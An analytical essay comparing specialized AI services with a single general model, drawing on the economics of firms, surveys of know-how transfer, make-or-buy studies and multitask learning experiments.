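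This is good evidence about how to build a system for one task, but much weaker evidence for using the same system for every task. After corresponding with Drexler, Shah himself thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems that specialize in particular bounded tasks. Drexler had made a similar point in his report, asking what inputs and what measure of success could efficiently train one system to produce results as different as driving and witty conversation. In their correspondence, he also told Shah that a unified agent looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden in an opaque box.

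A reader of Shah's summary proposed a mixture of the two approaches. Several services, such as an autocorrect program and a translator, could use one language service and send their errors back to it during training. Users would see separate products that shared part of a model and improved it together. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures were possible, but warned that the shared encoding would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to more services. If these mixtures are possible, the choice is largely about how much of a model the services should share.

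### How large are the lumps?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson thought that Drexler and his critics disagreed about the size of natural "lumps", sets of tasks that would cost much more if several systems did them separately. He compared the critics' fears to Marx and Engels's prediction that one firm would come to dominate each industry and that these firms would then merge. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. According to the make-or-buy literature, a firm benefits from making whatever it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or cannot easily buy through an arm's-length contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

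Hanson was right to ask how large the lumps are, but the experience of firms only partly answers his question. The limits on growth that Coase and Williamson described come from overstretched managers and untrustworthy owners, and they apply poorly to an AI model. The comparison with firms is most useful for close coordination, which does matter for AI. Otherwise, the absence of a single giant firm is weak evidence that no single model will do most intellectual work.

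Hanson also accused the critics of treating AI as uniform, with little internal structure, when even the best systems of the time had plenty. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't apply to Ngo, who expected structure and only doubted that people would design it. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, was undecided. Dividing a program into modules normally makes it easier to write, but McCluskey thought this mattered less in machine learning. He also suspected that people might underrate Drexler's services as they once underrated markets, because decentralized systems are hard to picture. He suggested self-driving cars as a test, expecting a car's software to combine more than ten independently trained networks if Drexler was right about modules, and fewer if Drexler was wrong. We could learn from such a count what engineers find practical, although a car with twelve networks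 might still be cheaper with one.

### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report appeared only months after fine-tuning became popular for language models, and it does not discuss foundation models. About four years later, Matthew Barnett argued that such models had changed the cost of automation. In his example, automating any one task, such as translating or driving, costs $1 trillion if a developer starts from nothing. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but two tasks cost $1.001 trillion instead of $2 trillion. A hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion.

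The figures are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on how Barnett divides the trillion. Let S be the cost of what all the tasks share and s the cost of what is particular to each. For n tasks, separate training costs n(S + s) and a shared model costs S + n·s, so sharing saves the fraction

(S / (S + s)) · ((n − 1) / n).

With Barnett's numbers, the saving is about 99 per cent for a hundred tasks. If the shared part cost only $100 billion and each adaptation $900 billion, the saving would be about 10 per cent, and Drexler's separately trained services would be nearly as cheap as a single model. In effect, Ngo is guessing that the shared cost, S, is large when he refers to common faculties, and Drexler is guessing that it is small when he refers to loosely coupled knowledge.

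Barnett also concluded that if most of the cost comes before the first task, companies might go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, whereas Hanson had expected innovation to come in small pieces. Barnett qualified this, because models gradually become more general and an early one may already be good enough for some tasks. He expected only a few firms to be able to afford the best general models.

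He still expected specialized AI, because a general model costs more to run. A developer who has adapted one to translation will want to compress it as far as quality allows. Translation probably doesn't need all of the model's generality, though running a company might. Suppose that a broad model translates a page for 1 cent and a smaller one does it equally well for 0.2 cents. If the smaller model costs $2 million to make, the developer recovers the money after 250 million pages. A popular translation service might translate that many quickly, but a tool for a few hundred patent lawyers probably never would.

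Barnett's argument is therefore good support for sharing the cost of training, but much weaker support for a single agent that does all the work, because many services could start from the same weights and run separately. Drexler moved some way towards this view in 2023. He said he had imagined specialized systems, and granted that language models showed how one general technology could supply many different services. But he pointed out that developers still adapt these models to particular tasks, which he thought made them cheaper and more reliable.

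### Claims that experiments could test

Most of the remaining disagreement depends on factual claims such as these:

- Training one network on several tasks takes less data or computation than training a separate network to the same standard for each. An experimenter can fix the total computation, train both ways, and repeat the comparison with tasks that have less and less in common. Drexler's argument implies that the saving will shrink quickly.
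- What a network learns for one task helps with a very different one. A reader of Shah's summary suggested connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Super Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then seeing how large the connecting weights become. Large weights might still be useless, so it would be better to cut the connections afterwards and measure how much worse each network performs.
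- Adapting a broad model to a new task costs a small fraction of training an equally good specialist from nothing. This is the assumption behind Barnett's figures, and developers can check it one task at a time.
- A smaller, specialized model can match a broad one on its own task and cost less per use, even after counting the cost of making it.
- A system trained as a whole does better than separately trained parts. If Shah is right, the parts should lead when data and computation are scarce, and the whole system should overtake them as both increase.
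- One agent does better than several when the parts of a task affect each other. A fair test would give both arrangements the same model and the same amount of computation, then vary how much the parts interact.
- A coordinator needs nearly as much knowledge as the services it directs. An experimenter can leave the services alone, put weaker and weaker models in charge of them, and see how fast the results get worse.

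## Surveys and experiments on passing know-how between people

Kogut and Zander's theory depends on two claims, that know-how is costly to move and that moving it costs less within a firm than between firms. Researchers have studied the first claim since the 1970s, mostly by asking engineers and managers about transfers they took part in. The surveys are good evidence that moving know-how is costly and that the cost depends heavily on what the recipient already knows. They are much weaker evidence that common ownership reduces the cost.

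### What a transfer costs

Several economists writing around 1970 treated knowledge as a public good, meaning that one more person could use it at no extra cost. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, tested this idea on manufacturing technology that companies moved between plants in different countries. He measured transfer cost as the value of all the resources needed to complete the move successfully. Kogut and Zander quote a range of 2 to 59 per cent from his work, which for a £50 million plant would be £1 million to £29.5 million. Treating knowledge as free is a tolerable approximation at the bottom of that range, but would leave the budget far too small at the top.

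Kogut and Zander list experience with earlier transfers, the technology's age, and the number of other firms using something similar as the main influences on transfer cost in Teece's data. They suggest that all three reflect codification, since people have usually written down more about an old and familiar process. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Engineers have also had longer to remove the faults from an old process, and if many firms use similar technology, the recipient's staff are more likely to know much of it already. Their knowledge would then lower the cost even if nobody had written a manual.

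Cost is also an awkward measure of difficulty. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, pointed out that measuring the cost of difficulty requires knowing what the same transfer would have cost without it. Companies rarely have that comparison, and they rely on faulty memories and on accounts that differ between projects. Teece's definition also covers only the cost of successful transfers. If a company spent £10 million teaching a plant and then gave up, the definition would exclude that spending, even though it is also evidence about transfer cost.

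The cost of passing on know-how also depends on how quickly a company wants to finish. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of twenty projects to set up plants abroad with American technology, estimated the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage rise in cost for each 1 per cent cut in time. If the elasticity were 1.5, finishing 10 per cent sooner would cost roughly 15 per cent more. The estimates were higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. A company that spends heavily to finish sooner will therefore look worse in a survey of cost and better in a survey of speed, even though its know-how is just as hard to teach.

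### Measuring codifiability and teachability

Zander and Kogut studied how quickly know-how is transferred, using the same questionnaire as Kogut and Zander's test of what firms keep in-house. They started from a published list of 100 major Swedish innovations. From those introduced since 1960, they identified 44, made by 20 firms, and received answers about 35, including a milk sterilizer, an air-cushioned lawnmower and a telephone exchange. The respondents were engineers who knew the product's history, usually one for each innovation.

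They measured codifiability with four statements. One was "A useful manual describing our manufacturing process can be written". Another concerned whether the company had extensive documentation of the critical parts of the process, and the other two whether software, either standard or written in-house, controlled much of the manufacturing. Five statements measured teachability, including "Educating and training new manufacturing personnel is a quick, easy job". To combine the answers, they put each statement on a common scale by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied:

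score = Σ (answer − average answer) / standard deviation.

Without this step, a statement that divided the engineers sharply would count for more than one on which they nearly agreed. Kogut and Zander used Cronbach's alpha to check that the statements in each scale belonged together. Alpha is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, and researchers often want at least 0.7. Teachability reached 0.785 and codifiability 0.678.

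These scales are reasonable for something so hard to measure, but the codifiability scale mixes what a company could write down (the statement about a useful manual) with what it already has (the other statements). Two companies with identical know-how could get different scores because one had recently bought new software.

Kogut and Zander treat codifiability, teachability and complexity as measures of one underlying quality, the tacitness of know-how. If they were, the scales should rise and fall together, but codifiability and teachability were almost uncorrelated (about 0.02 in magnitude). A tax code is entirely in writing but takes years to learn, while a good packer can show a newcomer how to fold a box in a minute, though she would find it tedious to describe. It seems better to ask separately whether people can write know-how down and whether they can teach it than to ask how tacit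 it is.

The scale for complexity is the weakest. Kogut and Zander define complexity as the number of critical elements that interact, but they measured it by the importance of four kinds of process: changing a material's properties, shaping it, cutting it to size and joining parts. A factory that did all four in separate buildings would score as highly as one where each step affected the next. The scale therefore doesn't capture interaction between parts, which makes a problem hard to divide among specialists in Nickerson and Zenger's theory.

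Zander and Kogut found that companies moved a manufacturing capability sooner when it was more codified and easier to teach. The time competitors took to imitate a product depended instead on how common knowledge of the manufacturing process already was among them, and on how continuously the innovator recombined its capabilities to improve the product or process. If this is right, a company can write manuals with less fear of imitation than Kogut and Zander's paradox suggests, because a manual may not help rivals who lack the background knowledge and those who have it may not need one.

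Hindsight could explain part of the result on speed. An engineer who remembers a smooth transfer is likely to say that the process was easy to teach, so his answer reflects the outcome it is supposed to explain. The time before a transfer also depends on when a company wants a foreign plant, which may have more to do with demand in Canada than with know-how. The sample included only products with substantial and growing sales, so it leaves out any that failed abroad because nobody there could learn to make them. Kogut and Zander also say they could not collect detailed data on the recipients, so teachability here describes the know-how as the teacher saw it.

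### Why good practice stays where it is

Szulanski frequently found performance gaps of two to one between otherwise comparable units of the same company, and some as large as ten to one. Managers tend to blame these gaps on motives, such as jealousy between divisions, a lack of reward for sharing, or a dislike of anything "not invented here". Szulanski compared these motives with explanations based on knowledge, a question similar to the one Williamson disputed with Kogut and Zander, but within a single firm.

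Eight companies took part in Szulanski's study, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. They chose 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as procedures for developing software and methods of costing. Szulanski asked them to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty and to leave out anything one person could do alone. For each transfer he sent one questionnaire to the unit that already had the practice, one to the unit receiving it and one to someone else involved. He got back 271, a response rate of 61 per cent. Asking all three was better than asking one engineer, because the two units would probably blame each other.

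Most questions offered answers from "Yes!" through "yes, but" and "no, not really" to "No!". Szulanski set out to explain stickiness, his term for the difficulty of a transfer. He measured it at four stages: deciding to make the transfer, putting the practice in place, getting it up to speed and making it routine. A fifth measure combined delays, overspending and the recipient's dissatisfaction. He also measured nine possible causes of stickiness. The scale for causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why a practice works, included whether useful manuals existed. The scale for absorptive capacity, the ability to take in outside knowledge by building on what one already knows, included whether the recipient had the necessary skills.

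He had nine causes and five measures of difficulty, so he used canonical correlation. It finds the weights that make a combination of the causes, a₁x₁ + … + a₉x₉, correlate as strongly as possible with a combination of the difficulties, b₁y₁ + … + b₅y₅. The correlation was 0.87, so the two combinations shared about three quarters of their variation. The weights on the causes were as follows.

| Possible cause of difficulty | Weight |
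|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.54 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organization gives little support to transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source not seen as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks capacity to retain new practices | −0.25 |

Szulanski concluded that the three largest barriers concern knowledge and clearly outweigh motivation. The negative weight at the bottom surprised him, because it means that units with weaker routines for holding on to a practice reported less trouble. He thinks these routines were mostly holding the old practice in place, and people had to unlearn it first. All the recipients had used the new practice for only four to eight months.

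His conclusion is too strong for the data. Respondents left many questions blank, so the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When he dropped the measure with the most missing answers, he could use 142, and the same three causes ranked highest. He considers only those three weights stable. Choosing fourteen weights to maximize a correlation will produce a fairly large one in a small sample, so 0.87 is probably an overestimate.

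A bigger problem is that some of the survey's questions seem to mix things the study treats as separate. Szulanski counts an arduous relationship as a knowledge barrier, because units that communicate badly cannot learn from each other. But only one of the three questions behind it is about ease of communication. The other two ask how willing each unit was to collaborate, from actively seeking it to doing so only when it had no choice, which sounds a lot like motivation. The scales for cause and effect also overlap. The measure of difficulty in putting a practice in place includes whether the recipient knew what questions to ask, which is hard to tell apart from the prior knowledge that is supposed to explain the difficulty. The eight companies had also all made transferring good practice a priority, and motivation may well have mattered more in firms that cared less about it.

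Even so, the survey substantially weakens the view that sharing depends mainly on rewards. It also shows that know-how can be hard to transfer between units with the same owner. It can't show whether firms transfer know-how better than markets do, because Szulanski surveyed no transfers between separate firms. The importance of the relationship between units does suggest that parts of one company can be as distant as strangers.

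### What an experiment can separate

In all these surveys, the units that received a practice easily probably differed from the others in many ways, including skill, willingness and quality of management, and the people judging them knew how the transfer had turned out. An experimenter can avoid both problems by assigning teams to groups at random and measuring sales instead of collecting opinions. She might offer some sales teams a bonus for sharing what works, give others time with the best performers, and leave the rest alone. If only the time with the best performers raised sales, that would be stronger evidence for Szulanski's view than more questionnaires could provide.

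A researcher could take pairs of people who had all worked together for the same length of time, and pay some pairs from one shared profit and others from two separate ones. If the pairs with separate profits taught each other just as quickly, common ownership would not be what speeds up the teaching. This could be done cheaply in a laboratory, although a few hours with strangers is very different from twenty years in the same trade.

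### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Much know-how stays in people's heads because, as Cowan, David and Foray argued, writing it down isn't worth the effort. Suppose an expert needs 300 hours to write a good manual, which saves 20 hours of teaching for each newcomer. The time saved matches the time spent writing with the fifteenth newcomer. A team that hires three people a year would take five years to reach that point, and the process may have changed by then, so the expert sensibly goes on teaching people one by one. If the team hired thirty people a year, the expert would write the manual. Whether know-how gets written down therefore depends partly on staff turnover as well as on the know-how itself.

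A survey can hardly distinguish know-how that can't be written down from know-how that nobody would pay to have written down. An engineer who agrees that a useful manual could be written is guessing if his company has never tried to write one, and an engineer who says it couldn't be written may only mean that nobody would pay for it.

Machine learning offers another way to transfer such know-how. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, call what a model learns from examples "codifiable to machines but not humans". The company pays to collect the examples and to train and run the model. This greatly changes the calculation Cowan, David and Foray had in mind, since one of the main costs of codifying know-how is the time of the person who has it.

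It supports their argument only in part. If a model picks up know-how from records of people's work, then the lack of a manual didn't prove that the know-how couldn't be passed on. But that doesn't show that the people who had it could have written it down, because nobody can read the know-how off the model's weights. The model also needs records to learn from. A company that stores its customer conversations has examples of how its best agents deal with an angry caller, but it has no examples of what Amara hears in a failing bearing unless someone has recorded the sound and noted what later broke.

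Ide and Talamàs build their theory on the economist Luis Garicano's model of how firms use experts. In that model, people solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more, so a firm can use an expert's know-how without anyone teaching it. The expert's time limits how many people he can help. If each novice has two problems a day that she can't solve and the expert needs 15 minutes for each problem, he spends half an hour a day on each novice and can support sixteen in an eight-hour day. An AI system with the same knowledge could support as many novices as the company has computing power for.

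The theory predicts that AI which can only advise mainly helps the least knowledgeable people, while AI that can also do the work itself mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who no longer need novices for routine jobs. Total output is higher in the second case. Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why studies seem to disagree. They cite some, including a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI benefited the least knowledgeable most and narrowed performance gaps, and others in which it complemented skilled workers and replaced less skilled ones. The explanation is neat, but the theory was fitted to findings that were already known, and it assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time.

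The studies in which the least knowledgeable gain most seem to conflict with Szulanski's survey, in which recipients' lack of related knowledge was the biggest barrier to transferring a practice. Part of the explanation is that a beginner has more room to improve than an expert. A novice with an assistant may also not be learning the practice at all. An assistant that suggests the next reply to a customer is directing the novice, as Demsetz's chemist directed the plant operator, and following a suggestion takes much less prior knowledge than mastering the skill behind it. To find out whether the novice has gained any know-how, we would have to test her without the assistant.

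A company pays to teach each person once, while an assistant adds to the cost of every task. If teaching a novice takes 20 hours of an expert's time at £60 an hour, it costs £1,200. At 10 pence a question, the same money would buy 12,000 answers from the assistant, which would last about five and a half years if she asked ten questions a day for 220 days a year. Many people change jobs sooner than that, so her employer may reasonably never teach her.

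## Statistical tests of what firms make and what they buy

Surveys of transfers inside one company cannot show whether common ownership makes know-how easier to transfer. Researchers can more readily check who does the work. Kogut and Zander found that Swedish companies tended to keep hard-to-teach know-how for their own plants and license the rest to outsiders, as their theory predicts. But fear of opportunism would produce nearly the same pattern, and the results of a later study designed to distinguish the two explanations favoured opportunism.

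### Swedish technology abroad

Kogut and Zander used the questionnaires behind their work on the speed of transfer. The engineers reported 82 occasions on which a company had moved the ability to make one of 35 innovations to a site outside Sweden. In 41 of these the recipient was a wholly owned subsidiary. The others were 26 licences, 12 joint ventures and three contracts of other kinds. A logit regression then estimated how the features of a technology changed the odds that it went to a subsidiary:

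ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.37 − 0.32C + 0.26X − 0.21E + …

Here p is the probability that the recipient is a subsidiary, C is codifiability, X is complexity and E is how easy the process is to teach. The dots stand for two other terms, the technology's age and the number of earlier transfers.

The coefficients are hard to compare directly because the engineers' answers varied more on some scales than on others. If a technology had an even chance of going to a subsidiary, making it one standard deviation more codifiable would lower that chance to about 33 per cent, and making it one standard deviation easier to teach would lower it to about 32 per cent. Making it one standard deviation more complex would raise the chance to about 65 per cent. All three effects are large and statistically significant.

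They passed it only narrowly, though, and the test counts the 82 transfers as separate pieces of evidence. The scales describe innovations, so every transfer of the milk sterilizer has the same scores, and a company that licensed it in Canada may well have licensed it in Australia too. If companies always used the same route for the same innovation, there would be only 35 independent cases. The t-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error and should be about 2 or more, would then shrink by a factor of roughly √(82/35), or 1.5, from 2.5, 2.1 and 2.6 to about 1.6, 1.4 and 1.7. That assumption is pessimistic, but even a milder one would make the results suggestive rather than firm.

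The results also depend on how one counts joint ventures. When Kogut and Zander grouped them with subsidiaries, which split the transfers 53 to 29, the estimates became less significant. They thought the uneven split might be responsible, but preferred to conclude that partners in a joint venture still know different things, so uncodified know-how moves less easily between them than between units of one company. This is possible, but each partner also has its own profits to look after, so opportunism could explain the weaker estimates just as well.

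Neither the technology's age nor the number of earlier transfers predicted the choice. Kogut and Zander concluded that both had stood in for tacitness in earlier research, and that their influence should disappear once researchers measured tacitness more directly. But neither predicted the choice even in a regression without the direct measures, so these data cannot show that measuring tacitness directly removes their influence.

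They also gave a reason for keeping a technology in-house that has little to do with how easy it is to teach. A company that licenses abroad doesn't learn how to make and sell things there, and often regrets it when the market grows. New technologies tend to be both the least codified and the most likely to lead to further opportunities, so a company might keep one in-house even if a licensee could learn it just as fast.

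### Why both explanations fit

The cost of teaching an outsider and the cost of the outsider's opportunism are easy to separate in theory. Suppose licensing a technology is worth £1 million more than using a subsidiary, before counting either cost, because the licensee already has a sales force. The subsidiary is still the better choice if the two costs together exceed £1 million. The table gives invented figures for four cases and shows the choice a company would make if it considered only one of the two costs.

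| Technology | Extra cost of teaching a licensee | Expected loss from opportunism | Choice on teaching cost alone | Choice on opportunism alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kit that anyone can assemble from a manual | £0.1m | £0.1m | License | License |
| A furnace process that takes years to learn | £3m | £2m | Subsidiary | Subsidiary |
| A secret recipe that fits on one page | £0.1m | £3m | License | Subsidiary |
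| The furnace process, with a licensee who could gain nothing by misusing it | £3m | £0.1m | Subsidiary | License |

Only cases like the recipe and the trustworthy licensee can be used to distinguish the explanations, and a sample of ordinary technologies may contain few of either. Most technologies are probably more like the kit or the furnace, because the two costs tend to rise together. Know-how that takes months to teach is also hard to write into a contract, and teaching it makes the companies depend on each other, as happened with Amara's and Jonas's companies.

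Suppose each extra point of difficulty adds £a to the extra cost of teaching and £b to the expected loss from opportunism, moving the balance towards the subsidiary by £(a + b). A study that measures difficulty and records the company's choice can estimate only the sum. The data will look the same whether a is £300,000 and b is zero or a is zero and b is £300,000. Kogut and Zander measured difficulty, but not the cost of teaching each recipient or the risk that the recipient would cheat, so their coefficients could reflect teaching costs, opportunism or both.

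They considered part of this objection, that complex technology might tie buyer and seller together, which would bring back Williamson's explanation. They replied that their scale measured how many kinds of knowledge the process combined, which has little to do with dependence, and that the argument did not account for their result for codifiability. The second reply is weak, because codifiability is where the contracting problem is most obvious.

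Their result does count against an older explanation of multinationals. Peter Buckley and Mark Casson had argued that companies keep knowledge inside because it is easy to transmit and hard to protect. If so, a company should be most careful with whatever is easiest to copy, like the recipe in the table. The Swedish companies instead tended to keep what was hardest to codify. But the innovations came from a list that used having a patent as one criterion for inclusion. A company can license a patented process with some confidence that it can stop others from copying it, so we can infer little from the Swedish evidence about secrets that the law doesn't protect.

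Tests of Williamson's theory can have the same problem if they leave out firms' capabilities. Mayer and Salomon (2006) pointed out that transaction cost economics usually holds a firm's capabilities constant, although these can also affect what it buys. Suppose a carmaker makes its own specialized gearboxes partly because a supplier would depend on the carmaker and partly because the carmaker's own engineers are better at the job. A study that measures only how specialized the tooling is will attribute both effects to the tooling. Williamson himself had called in 1999 for more research on how existing capabilities influence such choices.

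### Chip designers and chip factories

The semiconductor industry offers a cleaner case because making a chip has two distinct stages. Engineers design the circuit, and a factory then fabricates it in silicon. Some American firms, known as fabless firms, emerged that only design chips and leave fabrication to other companies. *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry* (Monteverde, 1995) explains their existence by how much the engineers at the two stages need to talk to each other.

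Monteverde used the term "unstructured technical dialog" for the talk that designers and process engineers need when published rules don't settle a question. Suppose a designer wants to place two wires slightly closer together than usual. If the factory has published a minimum distance, she can look it up and send a design file. If nobody knows what will happen at that distance, she and a process engineer have to discuss it, run a trial batch and discuss it again. Monteverde hypothesized that the more of this talk a chip requires, the more efficient it is for one firm to both design and make it. Fabless firms would then make sense where a design file can convey most of what the factory needs to know.

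This measures the interaction between two pieces of work, so it comes closer to what makes a problem hard to divide than Kogut and Zander's count of manufacturing processes does. Monteverde developed the hypothesis as a refinement of transaction cost theory, although it looks like a knowledge-based one. Engineers who learn each other's methods also make their companies dependent on each other, so if dialogue and integration go together, the result would support both theories.

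Macher (2006), in *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, studied the same industry from the knowledge-based side. He examined how firms most efficiently organize to solve different types of problem in developing technology, and how their choices affect performance. Nickerson and Zenger raised a similar question in theory. Performance is useful evidence because ownership shows only what managers chose, and they may have chosen badly.

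Distinguishing types of problem is important because firms don't assign projects at random. Suppose a difficult project, whose parts affect each other, takes 24 months if two firms share it and 18 if one firm does all of it, while a simple project takes 10 months either way. Sensible managers would keep the difficult projects inside and share the simple ones. Integrated projects would then take 18 months and shared ones 10, so integration would seem to slow the work down even though it saves six months on every difficult project. Comparing projects of the same type removes this error, but it would still not show whether the six months came from engineers who understood each other better or from engineers who had no reason to hold back their ideas.

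### Owning a supplier without buying from it

In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) used detailed data from the economy's goods-producing sectors to test whether firms own suppliers to get the goods they make. They studied firms whose upstream plants made inputs that their downstream plants could use. They found that roughly half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their firm's own downstream plants, and proposed that common ownership instead serves to move intangible inputs, which could include management skill and know-how.

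It is hard to explain the common ownership of those plants by the need to secure a particular part, since no part passes between them. Opportunism could still matter indirectly. A concrete company that owns a cement plant has a stronger bargaining position with its other cement suppliers, even if it never uses its own cement, because it could start using it. Or the company may own the cement plant simply because it acquired it in the same purchase as its concrete business.

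The main difficulty is that intangible inputs can also move without common ownership. Franchise chains teach their methods to thousands of restaurants they don't own, and consultants sell management advice. If a plant adopted its new owner's methods after a takeover, this would show that the methods had moved, but not that the owner couldn't have sold them to the plant. To explain why a company buys a plant instead of charging it for advice, we need to know what would go wrong if it sold the advice. Kogut and Zander's answer is that the plant's managers might find the advice hard to follow from outside the company. Williamson's is that they might follow it, stop paying and use it to compete. Atalay and colleagues give a good reason to look at know-how rather than goods, but their evidence about shipments cannot show which answer is right.

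Fresard, Hoberg and Phillips studied vertical acquisitions, in which companies buy firms at another stage of production, among almost 7,000 publicly traded firms between 1996 and 2008. They identified vertical links from the words in firms' product descriptions in annual filings. Vertical buyers were less likely to acquire firms in research-intensive industries and more likely to acquire firms in patent-intensive ones.

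A simple reading of Kogut and Zander might lead us to expect the reverse, because research in progress is mostly in people's heads and should belong inside one firm, while a patent puts at least the invention in writing. One explanation is that ownership affects effort. Researchers who own their company keep the gains from a discovery, and may work less hard for somebody else. Once they have the patent, there is less effort left to discourage. Still, industries with many patents do not necessarily have codified know-how, because a patent describes an invention but contains much less about how to run the factory. The result is therefore only weak evidence against their theory, but it is a reason not to assume that more knowledge calls for more integration.

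### Separating the explanations

Schilling and Steensma (2002), in *Disentangling the Theories of Firm Boundaries*, tried to separate the explanations by studying the steps between a technology and the way a company acquires it. They used a path model, which estimates each link in a chain of causes rather than only the relationship between the first and the last. The model links features of the technology, such as how unique it is and how hard to imitate, to the threat of opportunism that managers perceive. It also includes explanations based on a firm's resources and its future options. Measuring the perceived threat is better than inferring it from the type of technology, but perceptions are difficult to use as evidence about causes. *What Firms Do?*, by Kogut and Zander, raised the possibility that people suspect outsiders partly because they are outsiders. If so, a company that has always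 done its own research may see a threat because of its boundary, whereas the model treats the threat as a cause of the boundary.

Another approach is to find a condition that ought to strengthen one explanation and leave the other alone. Let D be how difficult the know-how is to codify, and let M be the condition, such as how weak the courts are in the recipient's country. The regression includes the product of the two:

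ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂M + b₃(D × M).

The coefficient b₃ measures how much the effect of difficulty increases with M. Suppose companies keep 50 per cent of easy technologies inside in all countries, but keep 55 per cent of difficult ones where courts are reliable and 80 per cent where courts are weak. Courts don't affect how well companies teach a technology, so the larger gap where courts are weak points to opportunism. If M instead measured how much a company's units share routines, a positive b₃ would favour Kogut and Zander.

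Eapen and Krishnan (2019), in *Transferring Tacit Know-How*, used similar tests on multinational firms, the same setting as the Swedish study. They asked whether companies transfer tacit know-how internally to guard against opportunism or to benefit from the routines their units share. Their results supported only the first explanation.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against Kogut and Zander's claim that opportunism often does not decide the matter. It doesn't show that know-how is cheap to teach, or that shared routines don't help. *The Underdetermined Knowledge-Based Theory of the MNC* suggests one way to reconcile the findings. It argues that firms are only one of many kinds of community whose members can exchange knowledge efficiently because they share norms, language and ways of thinking. If a licensee and licensor belong to the same community, they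 may understand each other as well as two subsidiaries would. Shared routines would then make a transfer much cheaper without giving the company any reason to keep it in-house.

Eapen and Krishnan found that fear of opportunism motivates internal transfers, but this gives a company little reason to merge AI services it already owns into one agent, since it has little opportunism to fear among them. It would have to merge them because know-how is hard to pass between separate systems, an explanation that the statistics on firms support only weakly. In AI, researchers can measure this difficulty more directly by comparing networks trained on one task with networks trained on several.

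## Experiments that train one model on many tasks

To measure how much one task helps another, researchers train one network on task A alone and another on A together with task B, and then compare how well each does A. The difference is the transfer gain:

G = (performance on A after training on A and B) − (performance on A after training on A alone).

Transfer is positive if G is above zero and negative if it is below. This definition doesn't specify the size of each network or how much data and computation it gets, and those choices can reverse the sign of G.

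### What to hold equal

Suppose a factory wants to find cracks in castings (task A) and read the serial numbers stamped on them (task B). It has 10 million labelled photographs for each task, and a network trained on both tasks scores 83 out of 100 at finding cracks. The table uses invented scores to compare this network with three networks trained only to find cracks.

| Held equal | The specialist | Specialist's score | Joint network's score | Transfer gain |
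|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on cracks | Same size, 10 million photographs | 80 | 83 | +3 |
| Total computation | Same size, 20 million photographs | 85 | 83 | −2 |
| Total size for the two tasks | Half the size, 10 million photographs | 77 | 83 | +6 |

If the factory can't get more photographs of cracks, the gain of 3 is the relevant figure. If it can, the loss of 2 is more relevant, because training the joint network took twice the computation of training the first specialist, and the factory could have used all of it on cracks. The gain of 6 matters if the factory does both tasks on every casting, since running two half-size specialists then takes about as much computation as running the joint network. If most castings need only one task, a half-size specialist can do it with half the computation, so the comparison unfairly favors the joint network.

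The results of real experiments can change sign in the same way. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks to extract five kinds of information from pictures of rooms, such as the distance to each point and the position of edges. A small network that did all five tasks was 19 per cent worse on average than five specialists of the same size, but 0.34 per cent better than five specialists each a fifth of its size. Someone could argue for either side by quoting only one of these figures.

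### Why tasks help or harm each other

Joint training can help because both tasks can use one shared representation. The network also learns to tell a mark in the metal from a shadow when it trains on photographs of serial numbers for task B, so in effect it has more data on task A. If ten photographs for B help it with A as much as one photograph for A would, then 10 million photographs for each task help it with A as much as 11 million photographs for A alone.

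Joint training can also act as regularization, meaning that it keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its data. If the factory happened to photograph most of its cracked castings in the evening, a specialist network might learn to associate dim light with cracks. A joint network is less likely to learn this shortcut because its weights must also serve a task for which dim light is irrelevant.

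The harm comes partly from conflicting gradients. A gradient lists how fast the error rises as each weight rises, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose two tasks share two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for task A and (−2, 1) for task B. Lowering the second weight reduces both errors, but the first weight has to fall for A and rise for B. A joint network follows the average, (0.5, 1). For a small step, the improvement on a task is proportional to the product of its own gradient and the one the network follows:

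- Task A improves by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 when trained alone, and by 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 when trained jointly.
- Task B improves by (−2) × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 5 when trained alone, and by −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0 when trained jointly.

In this example, the joint step achieves a quarter of the possible progress on A and none on B.

Limited capacity also hurts performance. A network has a fixed number of weights, so if two tasks need different features, each leaves less room for the other. A bigger network eases this problem but costs more to train and run.

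### Early experiments

Researchers still cite Rich Caruana's 1997 article on multitask learning as an early example of a network whose tasks share most of its weights. Two decades later, Standley and colleagues trained 31 networks to cover every possible grouping of five tasks. On average, small networks trained on pairs of tasks performed about 1 per cent worse than single-task networks half their size, while larger ones performed about 14 per cent better. A few very large gains in detecting edges and keypoints account for much of the 14 per cent improvement.

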